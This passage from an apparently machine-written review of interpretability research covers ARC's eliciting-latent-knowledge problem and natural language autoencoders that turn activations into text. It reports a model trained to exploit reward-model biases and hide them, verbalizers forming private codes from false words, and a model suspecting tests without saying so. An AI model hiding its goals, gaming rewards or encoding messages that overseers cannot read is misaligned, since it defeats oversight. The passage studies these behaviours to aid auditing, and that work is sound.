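A small remainder wouldn't show that a model lacks unfamiliar concepts either, because Korznikov and colleagues found that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the true features. Evidence of an unfamiliar concept would have to come from a specific pattern in the remainder that passed Pierucci and colleagues' tests for a representation with no human counterpart.

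### Models that agree with one another

If different networks consistently learned the same representations, it would support the natural abstraction hypothesis and make it less likely that models use concepts people lack. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks get larger, even when one is trained on images and another on text.

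To compare two models, a researcher can give them matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and ask which items each model places close together. If Aᵢ is the set of the k items nearest to item i in one model and Bᵢ is the set in the other, then

agreement = average over i of |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

which is the share of neighbours that the two have in common. Unrelated models would agree by chance at a rate of k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, that is about 1 percent.

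Other measures compare all the distances or correlations at once, and their chance level is much less stable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this level rises with the number of dimensions, so wide models score as similar even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. That gives 400 chances of a lucky match for two 20-layer models and 3,600 for two 60-layer models.

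To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing, so that each picture goes with the wrong text, and repeat the whole search for the best match many times. If c is a level that shuffled scores rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if that is negative. After this correction, the growing similarity on the global measures largely disappeared. Agreement about neighbours survived, including between image and language models, but agreement about how far away the neighbours are did not. Gröger and colleagues named the weaker claim after Aristotle.

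In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that "local" is the wrong word for the agreement that survived. They point out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure also ignored distances, while the global ones used them. They therefore tested a global measure that ignores distances. They joined all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total link length, then counted the links that two models shared. Agreement on this measure also survived the correction and generally grew with model size, but it weakened when they required the link lengths to match as well.

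They seem right to conclude that models agree more on which things are related than on how closely those things are related. The evidence for global agreement is less clear, because such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Those links make up more than half of the tree, so some of the apparent global agreement may be local agreement measured again.

None of this settles whether the models rely on the same features as people, and the image experiments suggest that they may not. Alterations designed to fool one network often fool others too. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the networks learning similar non-robust features, which are patterns that people don't notice. They trained five other network designs on relabelled pictures made with one classifier. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also the most easily fooled by alterations made for that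 classifier.

Captions also bias the comparison, because people who write them mention what they noticed in the picture. A comparison based on captions can show that two models share human distinctions, but it is unlikely to reveal a shared distinction that no caption writer had in mind. Comparing the pictures each model represents as most similar with the pictures people judge most similar would test more directly whether models use concepts that people lack.

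### Methods that find what they look for

Pierucci and colleagues ask why researchers keep reporting familiar concepts such as refusal, sentiment and location when a network could organise information in an enormous number of ways. They compare this to a question attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who wondered why people had seen no sign of extraterrestrial life if the universe had so much room for it. They argue that researchers find familiar concepts because they mostly use methods that start from human concepts.

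A technique called network dissection shows how this happens. Researchers start with pictures in which people have marked regions showing things from a fixed list, such as airplanes or grass. They compare each marked region with the region where a unit in the network is most active:

overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

The unit gets the label with the best overlap. Freiesleben points out that the threshold for a match was just 4 percent, and that the best examples reached only about 30 percent. A unit that tracked something nobody had named could be labeled an airplane detector because it was often active on wings. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem, in which the best explanation on a list may be false because the true one isn't on it.

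Other methods have similar limits. Freiesleben notes that a method that learns a concept from examples can't find a non-human one, since nobody could supply the examples. The Jacobian lens can output only words and word pieces from the model's vocabulary. Even with sparse autoencoders, researchers often judge the features by whether a person or another model can name them.

A little probability shows what this does to the evidence. When a method produces a human label for a representation, the odds that the representation is a familiar concept change like this:

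new odds = old odds × P(label | familiar) / P(label | unfamiliar)

If a method almost always finds a label, whether or not the representation matches a human concept, then finding one barely changes the odds that it does. A thousand labels from such a method provide little more evidence than one.

The argument explains why researchers might have missed unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't make those concepts more likely to exist. A method that found only human concepts would give the same results if there were no others to find. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking at models whose inputs people struggle to describe. For example, an electronic nose records how a set of gas sensors responds over time, and a network trained on those readings may draw useful distinctions that match no human category of smell. Such a network would be a good place to look for concepts that people lack, although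 a chemist might learn them quickly.

### Olah's conjecture

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described Chris Olah's conjecture about how interpretability changes as models improve. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, and better ones become harder because their abstractions are confused. Around human level the abstractions become crisp and familiar, and beyond it they grow increasingly alien. If Olah is right, the success of interpretability methods on today's models is a poor guide to how well they will work on much stronger ones.

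Cammarata's retrained image model had a cleaner last layer, which fits the part of the curve where interpretability improves as models get stronger. The later decline has much less support. Lomasov and colleagues appear to describe it, but they compared layers rather than models of different strengths. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human player, yet people seem to have been able to learn at least some of its unfamiliar concepts.

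The curve also treats human level as a single point. Pierucci and colleagues cite Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who argues that machine and human intelligence cannot be compared on a single scale. A language model might be well past human level in one subject, where its abstractions could be alien, and below human level in another, where they could be confused.

Chess avoids that difficulty because ratings put people and programs on one scale. A researcher could train a series of networks of the same design, from beginner strength to well beyond the world champion, and probe each for the ideas that players have names for. The researcher would have to probe only the layers before those that prepare the move. If Olah's conjecture is right, the named ideas would become easier to find up to about the level of the best human players, and harder after that.

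## How to tell a faithful translation from a plausible one

A method that finds words for almost anything provides little evidence about any one representation, so researchers need a way to tell whether a description reflects what an activation contains or only what a sensible reader would have guessed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed this problem in 2021, before any tool could turn a single activation into several paragraphs of English. Such tools now exist, and their descriptions are often useful, but most of the details in them are wrong.

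### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI uses a predictor to forecast what the camera will show under each plan, then carries out the plan with the best-looking forecast, even if that plan leaves a fake in the diamond's place. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor would probably have had to infer that the diamond was gone. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

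People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each position in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and

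loss(direct translator) = loss(human simulator)

If the people who label the training examples make mistakes, a reporter that simulates their answers scores better than one that translates what the model knows, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters disagree only in cases that would fool a person, and those are the cases where people need a reporter.

The Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world to a human's. The vault is a fairly favorable example because people already have the concepts "diamond" and "vault". If a representation matched no human concept, people could not label even the easy cases.

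Early the next year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, one popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second model guess the predictor's activations. This seems to put the human simulator at a disadvantage. The human simulator gives the same answers for any two internal states that produce the same video, so its answers can't help the second model tell those states apart.

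ARC objected that the reporter and the second model could develop a code. The reporter might encode information in its phrasing, which researchers could block by stripping out everything but the meaning. It might also encode information in claims that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. This is harder to block, because a believable false story can identify an internal state as well as a true one. ARC was unsure whether a reporter could compute such a code efficiently, and considered it pessimistic to assume that it could.

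### From an activation to prose and back

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method much like that proposal in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They start with three copies of one language model. The first, the target, is the model they want to read, and it never changes. They train the second, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into text, and the third, the reconstructor, to turn that text back into an activation.

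The researchers run a passage through the target and save the activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They scale h to length 1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector, with h inserted where the embedding of one token would normally go. It writes four or five short passages, z. The reconstructor reads z without seeing h and outputs an estimate ĥ. Training then minimises

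L = average of |h − ĥ|²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, the same score they use for sparse autoencoders.

An untrained verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to name the four or five features a language model would most likely be using to predict what came next. For a passage about Korean history that stopped partway through the name "Joseon", Claude listed the style of a historical chronicle and the need to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This usually brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

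Claude wrote the summaries without seeing any activations. They are an intelligent reader's guesses about what a model might be thinking, so a verbalizer that has had only the warm start resembles ARC's human simulator. Anything beyond such guesses has to come from the next stage. In that stage, the verbalizer writes explanations, the reconstructor turns them into activations, and training makes explanations with a lower error more likely. The reconstructor is trained on the same explanations at the same time. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start version helps keep the text readable. Training in this stage never rewards an explanation for being true. By the end of it, the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

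### What the explanations helped researchers find

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian well before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each involving a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the language the model would later use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

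Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed from this that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language because of faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. They searched the data and found examples that fit. This is their most convincing case, because the explanations led to a prediction about something outside the autoencoder, and that prediction could easily have been false.

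They also used explanations to steer the model. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended "had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, with cheese in place of carrots, and converted both versions into activations. The difference gives a direction to add to the model's own activation:

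Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

With enough of Δ added, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were garbled.

Adding "mouse" to an activation might only make the word "mouse" more likely. To address this, the researchers used a prompt that asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. Because the edit included neither "odd" nor "even", this is better evidence than the "mouse" example that an edit changed something the model used to choose its answer.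 But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

In the largest test, an AI auditor had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time. Auditors without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

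A success rate of 15 percent is low, though the improvement is large. The autoencoder helped auditors connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but it did not help them find significantly more of those behaviours. The choice of layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that linked them.

### Themes, names and details

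Many claims in the explanations are about the text the target was reading, so researchers can check them against that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the explanations for Opus 4.6 into separate claims and judge each one. About 64 percent of claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 28 percent of claims that named an entity and 24 percent of claims about specific details. False claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For example, when the passage was about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real Korean chronicle that did not appear in the passage.

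*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The researchers gave a judge model the explanations without the original text and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. It was right 97 to 99 percent of the time. But when the judge compared the explanations with the text, it rated 76 to 93 percent of their claims as unsupported or contradicted, so an explanation can evidently be very informative even when it is mostly wrong.

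In one of their examples, the text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Scott Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are false, but a reconstructor could still use the letters that "Gellell" and "Ellzell" share with "Grizzell", along with the explanation's correct indication that the passage is revealing someone's real name.

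These rates depend on what counts as an error. Lek and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the text states or implies it. If an explanation correctly reported that a model was planning to write "rabbit", their judge might mark it unsupported because the word had not yet appeared. Some of the apparent confabulations could therefore be true statements about the model, though the three invented surnames clearly are not.

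The studies also report different effects of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The explanations also became more informative and, for example, better distinguished "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book".

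### Starting from false statements

If good reconstruction required true explanations, training should correct a verbalizer that started with false ones. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by repeating Anthropic's training with a different warm start, for which they told Claude to work out what a model might be thinking about and then write something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft had come from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal.

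After the warm start, the autoencoder trained on false statements explained 33 percent of the variance, compared with 61 percent for a control trained on ordinary summaries. By the end of training it had nearly caught up, scoring 0.68 to the control's 0.70. But a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated 99.3 percent of its claims implausible, meaning they did not fit the passage. Training had raised the share of plausible claims only from 0.08 to 0.7 percent. In the control, training cut the share from 21 to 7.6 percent.

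Claude did not manage to make everything false, since it nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly. Other experiments suggest that this matters a great deal. Removing the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the earlier paragraphs made little difference. A verbalizer trained to write only that final paragraph still reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the subject in ways the reconstructor could learn to use. For example, it might have learned to associate "Portuguese fishing villages" with texts about crafts.

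Training did remove some kinds of error. In another run, the researchers gave every warm-start summary an extra sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and it disappeared from the explanations within the first 12 percent of the reconstruction training. Because the sentence was identical in every explanation, it used up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another. False claims that vary with the activation do help the reconstructor, so training doesn't penalize them.

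Measurements of accuracy differ between models as well as between judges:

| Source of the estimate | Target model | Judge | Claims judged supported or plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% (themes), 28% (entities), 24% (details) |
| Lek and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% |
| Lek and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% |
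| Lek and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17% |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7% |
| Control in the false-start experiment | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |

The two figures for Qwen2.5-7B are close, although they come from different judges and separately trained autoencoders. The larger open models do better under the same judge, so Qwen2.5-7B may be an unusually bad case. Its results therefore don't show that an autoencoder for Opus 4.6 would tolerate false statements to the same degree. A higher score would not explain any difference, though, because the Opus 4.6 autoencoder reached only about 0.61, lower than either Qwen autoencoder in the false-start experiment.

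### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto used the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder to test how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The method changes a single claim in an explanation to a false alternative, runs the reconstructor again and measures how far the score falls:

drop = score(explanation) − score(explanation with one claim changed)

The score is the similarity between ĥ and h, rescaled so that a mismatched activation would score 0 and a perfect match would score 1. The explanations averaged 0.84. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims, and changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only about 2 percent of cases. The share was 4 percent with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 percent with 0.10.

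Dingeto treats the 2 percent as a lower bound because the test often misses content that is present. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected that topic only 28 percent of the time. The result also depends on whether the judge model edits only the intended claim. The first judge Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made the reconstruction seem about seven times as dependent on specific claims as it was. A second judge limited its edits to the intended claim 99 percent of the time.

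An explanation's score seems to depend mostly on whether it conveys the text's general subject. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89 percent of its score, while blanking out the content words left 4 percent. Simple probes on the activations also recovered the general subject about three times as well as specific facts. Many of the facts may not be in the activation in a readable form, in which case the verbalizer's versions of them would be guesses.

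Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on stories made from a template, where the correct content of every activation was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror and went on to paint. This explanation scored 0.94. Changing "Mia", the only correct word, hardly affected the score, but changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. The story mentioned an activity only after the point where Dingeto read the activation, so "paint" could not have described what the activation held. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in which false words carried real information, much as ARC had feared.

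All five standard training runs produced such codes. Dingeto exposed them by replacing the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on that verbalizer's output. The score depended on 53 to 89 percent of the coded words with the original reconstructor, but on only 8 to 23 percent with the independent one. The score still depended on true claims, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. When Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction, the verbalizer restructured its sentences, but the share of such claims did not change. Training the target model to keep chosen facts readable did remove the codes.

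Anthropic's own tests found little sign of hidden codes. Shuffling the passages of an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. These tests should catch a code that depends on wording or order, but they would miss one in which "market" stands for a forest, because the altered explanation would still refer to a market.

### Whose knowledge the verbalizer reports

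A verbalizer is itself a language model, so its descriptions may reflect information from its own training instead of information in the target model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues studied this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (ICML 2026). They tested two earlier methods, but not natural language autoencoders, on models with about 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another run of a model and uses the text the model generates as the description. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

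The verbalizers LIT and Patchscopes had both done well on benchmarks that ask for facts about something in the text, such as the currency of a country. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only baseline averaged 64 percent, the same as LIT and well above the 38 percent for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, it beat both methods. These benchmarks can show that an activation still contains information about the text, but not that a verbalizer has found anything a reader of the text would have missed.

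The researchers then trained another model to recover the text from the activations and asked an ordinary model to answer from the recovered text. When given the activations for all the tokens, this two-step method matched LIT on most of the tasks. A verbalizer could be doing the same thing internally, working out what the target had read and reporting what a reader would conclude. It would then closely resemble ARC's human simulator.

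To separate the two kinds of knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the target facts that the verbalizer did not have. They invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes followed stereotypes associated with the names, LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer helped predict them, its accuracy fell to 3 percent. When they invented both the names and the attributes, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers.

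The reverse test paired a verbalizer that had information about the invented people with a target model that did not. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, since the target had no answers to translate. Patchscopes and LIT scored between 12 and 50 percent, depending on the question, so the verbalizer was supplying the answers itself.

In Anthropic's audit, the verbalizer began as a copy of the deliberately misaligned model, so it had also learned about the fictional Oxford paper. When its explanations mentioned reward-model bias, the idea could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's training. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what is wrong with the model, because both routes expose the problem, but it makes the audit weaker evidence that the explanations translate activations faithfully. Researchers could test this by starting the verbalizer from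 a version of Haiku 3.5 that was not trained on the documents. The test looks feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, from informal checks, that autoencoders work well across versions of the same model.

### What a good reconstruction score shows

A high score shows that the text contains enough information for one particular reconstructor to produce something close to the original activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this tests whether the text identifies an activation, not whether it describes it correctly. People often identify things with incorrect descriptions. Someone at a party can pick out a stranger as "the man drinking whisky" even if his glass contains iced tea. Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in people's accounts of their own minds, which can differ from the process that governed their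 behaviour.

The score can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Suppose an explanation correctly says that it is horizontal. The reconstructor must still choose a single direction, so it might guess right. Its squared error is then 0 if the activation points right and 4 if it points left, which averages 2. Without the explanation, the same guess would have errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The explanation has ruled out half the possibilities and earned nothing. In general, the lowest possible error for activations of length 1 is

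2 − 2|μ|

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Any information that leaves μ unchanged has no effect on the score.

Lek and colleagues therefore built a version called Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has to remove the noise. The noisy copy might be consistent with both right and up, and the word "horizontal" would then be enough to identify right. Compared with their own standard autoencoders, Flow-NLA cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma and from 81 to 73 percent for Apertus, with little change in how informative the explanations were. Rewarding more kinds of information helps, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted in all three models.

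### Checks that catch different errors

An independent reconstructor is the most direct check for a private code, because the code only works if both sides share it. The new reconstructor has to be good, or every score will fall and the comparison will be useless. This check also can't catch false statements that any competent reader would find informative. For example, "Tracy Ellzell" might help a new reconstructor almost as much as the old one.

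Changing claims one at a time shows which ones the reconstruction depends on, but not which are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from explanations for Opus 4.6 usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The difference was clear on average but too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Interventions on the target instead test whether the content of a claim affects the model's behaviour. Steering from rabbit to mouse does not fully test the verbalizer's accuracy, because the reconstructor produces the direction from two pieces of text. That direction might have pushed the model towards "mouse" even if the verbalizer had been wrong about the rabbit. A useful control would be to make the same kind of edit to a claim known to be false. If that steered the model equally well, the success with the rabbit would be little evidence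 that the verbalizer had read the activation correctly. The layer also matters. Replacing the activation outright with the edited version changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used the layer in which earlier work had located the planning, but not in Opus 4.6.

Researchers can also test a claim by changing the situation it is about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for claims that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, a belief nobody can observe directly. This suspicion appeared in the explanations for more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote it down. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations they tried. The rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. These results are good evidence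 that the explanations track something related to the suspicion, but the rates may still be inaccurate. On a blackmail test, suspicion appeared less often in the explanations than in the model's own writing.

Repetition takes less work to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims which recurred were more likely to be true. In the language-switching case, the explanations mentioned Russian repeatedly, whereas an invented quotation tends to appear once. But a verbalizer with a consistent bias will repeat its errors. The sentence about Carthage, for example, would have passed any test of repetition right after the warm start that used it. Comparing verbalizers that started from different summaries would help, since they are less likely to share a bias.

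The strongest confirmation of an explanation comes from evidence produced without the autoencoder that wrote it. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The researchers then traced which sparse autoencoder features influenced the reply, and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active while the model was still reading the question. Anthropic recommends using explanations this way, as a source of themes to investigate with other methods.

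Such checks are hardest to apply to unfamiliar representations. A researcher can check "Russian" against the training data and "491" against a sum, but has nothing to check a description against when people have no concept for what it describes. The verbalizer's prompt makes this worse because it always asks for an explanation, without the option of saying that no words fit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer may be unable to express some information, such as a hidden trigger that a model responds to but can't describe, even though other tools can detect it. For a representation like that, only an intervention could show that the explanation had left out what matters.

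## Criteria for deciding when to stop

Researchers have no agreed rule for when to stop trying to translate a representation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team sets deadlines for exploratory projects, but these don't depend on whether the representation is noise, an ordinary concept or something stranger. Pierucci and colleagues come closer to a rule by describing marks of a representation that has no human counterpart, though they call their procedure an abstract framework and not a complete algorithm. For now, researchers have to assemble criteria from several works, most of which address a different question. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because they often settle the matter.

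*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, holds that a useful explanation must be faithful to the model's computation, legible to a person and broad enough to hold across examples, and that researchers cannot sacrifice faithfulness for the other two. So a researcher should stop simplifying a description when simplifying it further would make it false, even if it is still too long for anyone to read.

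### Whether there is anything to translate

A researcher can begin by looking for the same structure in a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues recommend doing this routinely, because labels for random networks can score about as well as labels for trained ones. They tried networks with a model's original starting weights, and networks where each trained weight matrix was replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second kind is a harder test because it resembled the trained model more closely on the standard measures.

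A feature that fires on Japanese characters would probably also appear in a random network, because the characters differ from other text before the model processes them. The researcher can usually stop translating such a feature without losing anything. But if the trained network may have learned to use a structure that any random network would have, the researcher has reason to intervene on it before stopping.

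Interventions show whether the structure matters. Pierucci and colleagues want them compared with random changes of the same size, and cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on artificial languages to explain why. Some autoencoder features there tracked an interpretable property of the input but had little influence on the computation. To weigh the results, they suggest a Bayes factor:

BF = P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₀)

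Two hypotheses could explain D, the data from the interventions and their controls. H₀ attributes every change in the output to context and general disruption, while H₁ adds an effect specific to the representation. A Bayes factor of 20 in favor of H₁ would turn even odds into odds of 20 to 1 that the specific effect exists. The researcher has to fix both hypotheses before looking at the data. The researcher also has to estimate the size of the effect separately, because a large enough experiment can give overwhelming evidence for an effect too small to matter.

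There is little reason to keep translating a representation if random changes to the model's activations affect its output as much as changes to that representation do. One failed ablation isn't enough reason to stop, because other components can compensate for the part a researcher removes. Steering in the opposite direction, or replacing the activation with one from another input, is a fairer test.

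The researcher should also look at the feature's neighbours. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". By itself it looks like a very odd concept, but a second feature fires only on "state". The autoencoder had split an ordinary category at an arbitrary place. Each feature had a reasonable label, and an expert saw the problem only by reading their examples side by side.

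### Labels that conflict while effects stay the same

Researchers may find a real structure that the model uses but be unable to settle on a label for it. Pierucci and colleagues treat varying labels with stable measured effects as a sign that humans lack a concept for the structure. Both conditions must hold. If the effects vary too, the researcher has probably picked out the wrong unit.

Kim and colleagues offer a way to measure how much labels conflict. They collected explanations from three language models for each of 16,384 autoencoder features and grouped phrases with similar meanings. A phrase earns full credit if all three models said something like it, half if two did and nothing if only one did. Imagine that two models describe a feature only as "Japanese text" and the other describes it only as "Bulgarian word endings". The agreement score is then

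(½ + ½ + 0) / 3 = ⅓

Three researchers with interpretability experience each spent about two hours reviewing the features with this system. Each gave final verdicts on roughly 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. By these estimates, 45 to 51 percent of the features had good explanations. Most of the others, 43 to 46 percent of the total, were labeled "noisy activation", meaning their examples had no coherent pattern. The percentages are rough because the classifier's judgments matched a more careful review much less closely than the experts' own judgments did.

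Kim and colleagues attribute noisy activation to the autoencoder and recommend retraining it. They are probably right about most of these features, but a feature that tracked something outside the experts' concepts would also appear to have no coherent pattern. Because the system includes no interventions, it could not be used to distinguish the two cases. A "noisy" feature would be worth re-examining if it turned out to have a specific effect that held up on new text.

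An explanation that seems inadequate sometimes proves adequate on a second look. One expert marked the suggested label "missing" as inadequate for a feature because few examples seemed to match it. The expert later noticed that other examples expressed the idea in different words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the verdict. The expert had only twenty passages to judge from. Another participant wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature fired, but the system did not allow it.

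Automatic scores cannot replace this kind of reading. A rule based only on scores passed 58 percent of the features that the careful review had judged noisy. Using three language models does not provide three independent methods if they all read similar passages. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined features that distinguish the summaries a model rates highly from those it rates poorly. The features' published labels mentioned things like numbers and code and had little to do with writing quality. One small model had written all the labels from the passages that activated each feature most strongly. It would be better to compare a label based on such passages with one based on the effects of steering and one from a natural language autoencoder. If these labels still conflicted and the steering effects remained consistent, the researcher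 would have a reason to consider stopping.

### When a longer description no longer pays

Researchers can usually improve a vague label by adding exceptions, so they need a way to tell when the additions have stopped helping. The minimum description length principle provides one. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply it to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression*. They imagine someone sending a model's activations to a friend in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for every token, the strengths of the active features. The best autoencoder gives the shortest total message at a given level of accuracy.

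They illustrate this with GPT-2. In a public autoencoder for the model, about 65 of 25,000 features are active on each token. Sending each one takes 7 bits for its strength and log₂ 25,000 bits to say which feature it is:

65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) ≈ 1,405 bits per token

Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, with just one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues say this would take 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder takes the fewest bits whichever figure is right, although it has the advantage of leaving out some of the information.

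On pictures of handwritten digits, the shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes. Autoencoders with too many features learned whole digits, and those with too few learned small fragments. It is encouraging that the shortest description used parts a person might have chosen, but handwriting is an easy case because people make digits out of strokes.

The same arithmetic can help decide whether a combination of concepts deserves its own word. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens, saying whether it is on costs on average

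H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. Take two features that are each active on 10 percent of tokens. Reporting them separately costs 0.94 bits. The alternative is to use three features, one for tokens with both and one each for tokens with only the first or only the second. If the original features are unrelated, this costs slightly more, at 0.95 bits. If they occur together on 8 percent of tokens, it costs only 0.69, and a word for the combination is worth having.

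Ayonrinde and colleagues measure features, not the labels that people give them. Extending the idea to labels means counting the label as part of the message. The total cost of describing a feature's activity over n tokens is then

total = length of the description + n × cost per token with that description

Suppose a feature is active on 1 percent of tokens. Without a label, recording whether it is on takes H(0.01), or about 0.081 bits per token. A researcher writes the 120-bit label "Russian endings" (fifteen characters at 8 bits each). The label helps the reader predict where the feature will fire, so the number of bits per token falls to 0.052. This would happen if, for instance, the label fitted 1 percent of tokens and the feature fired on 54 percent of those. A 600-bit label (seventy-five characters) raises that share to 78 percent and lowers the number of bits per token to 0.030.

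The label has paid for itself after

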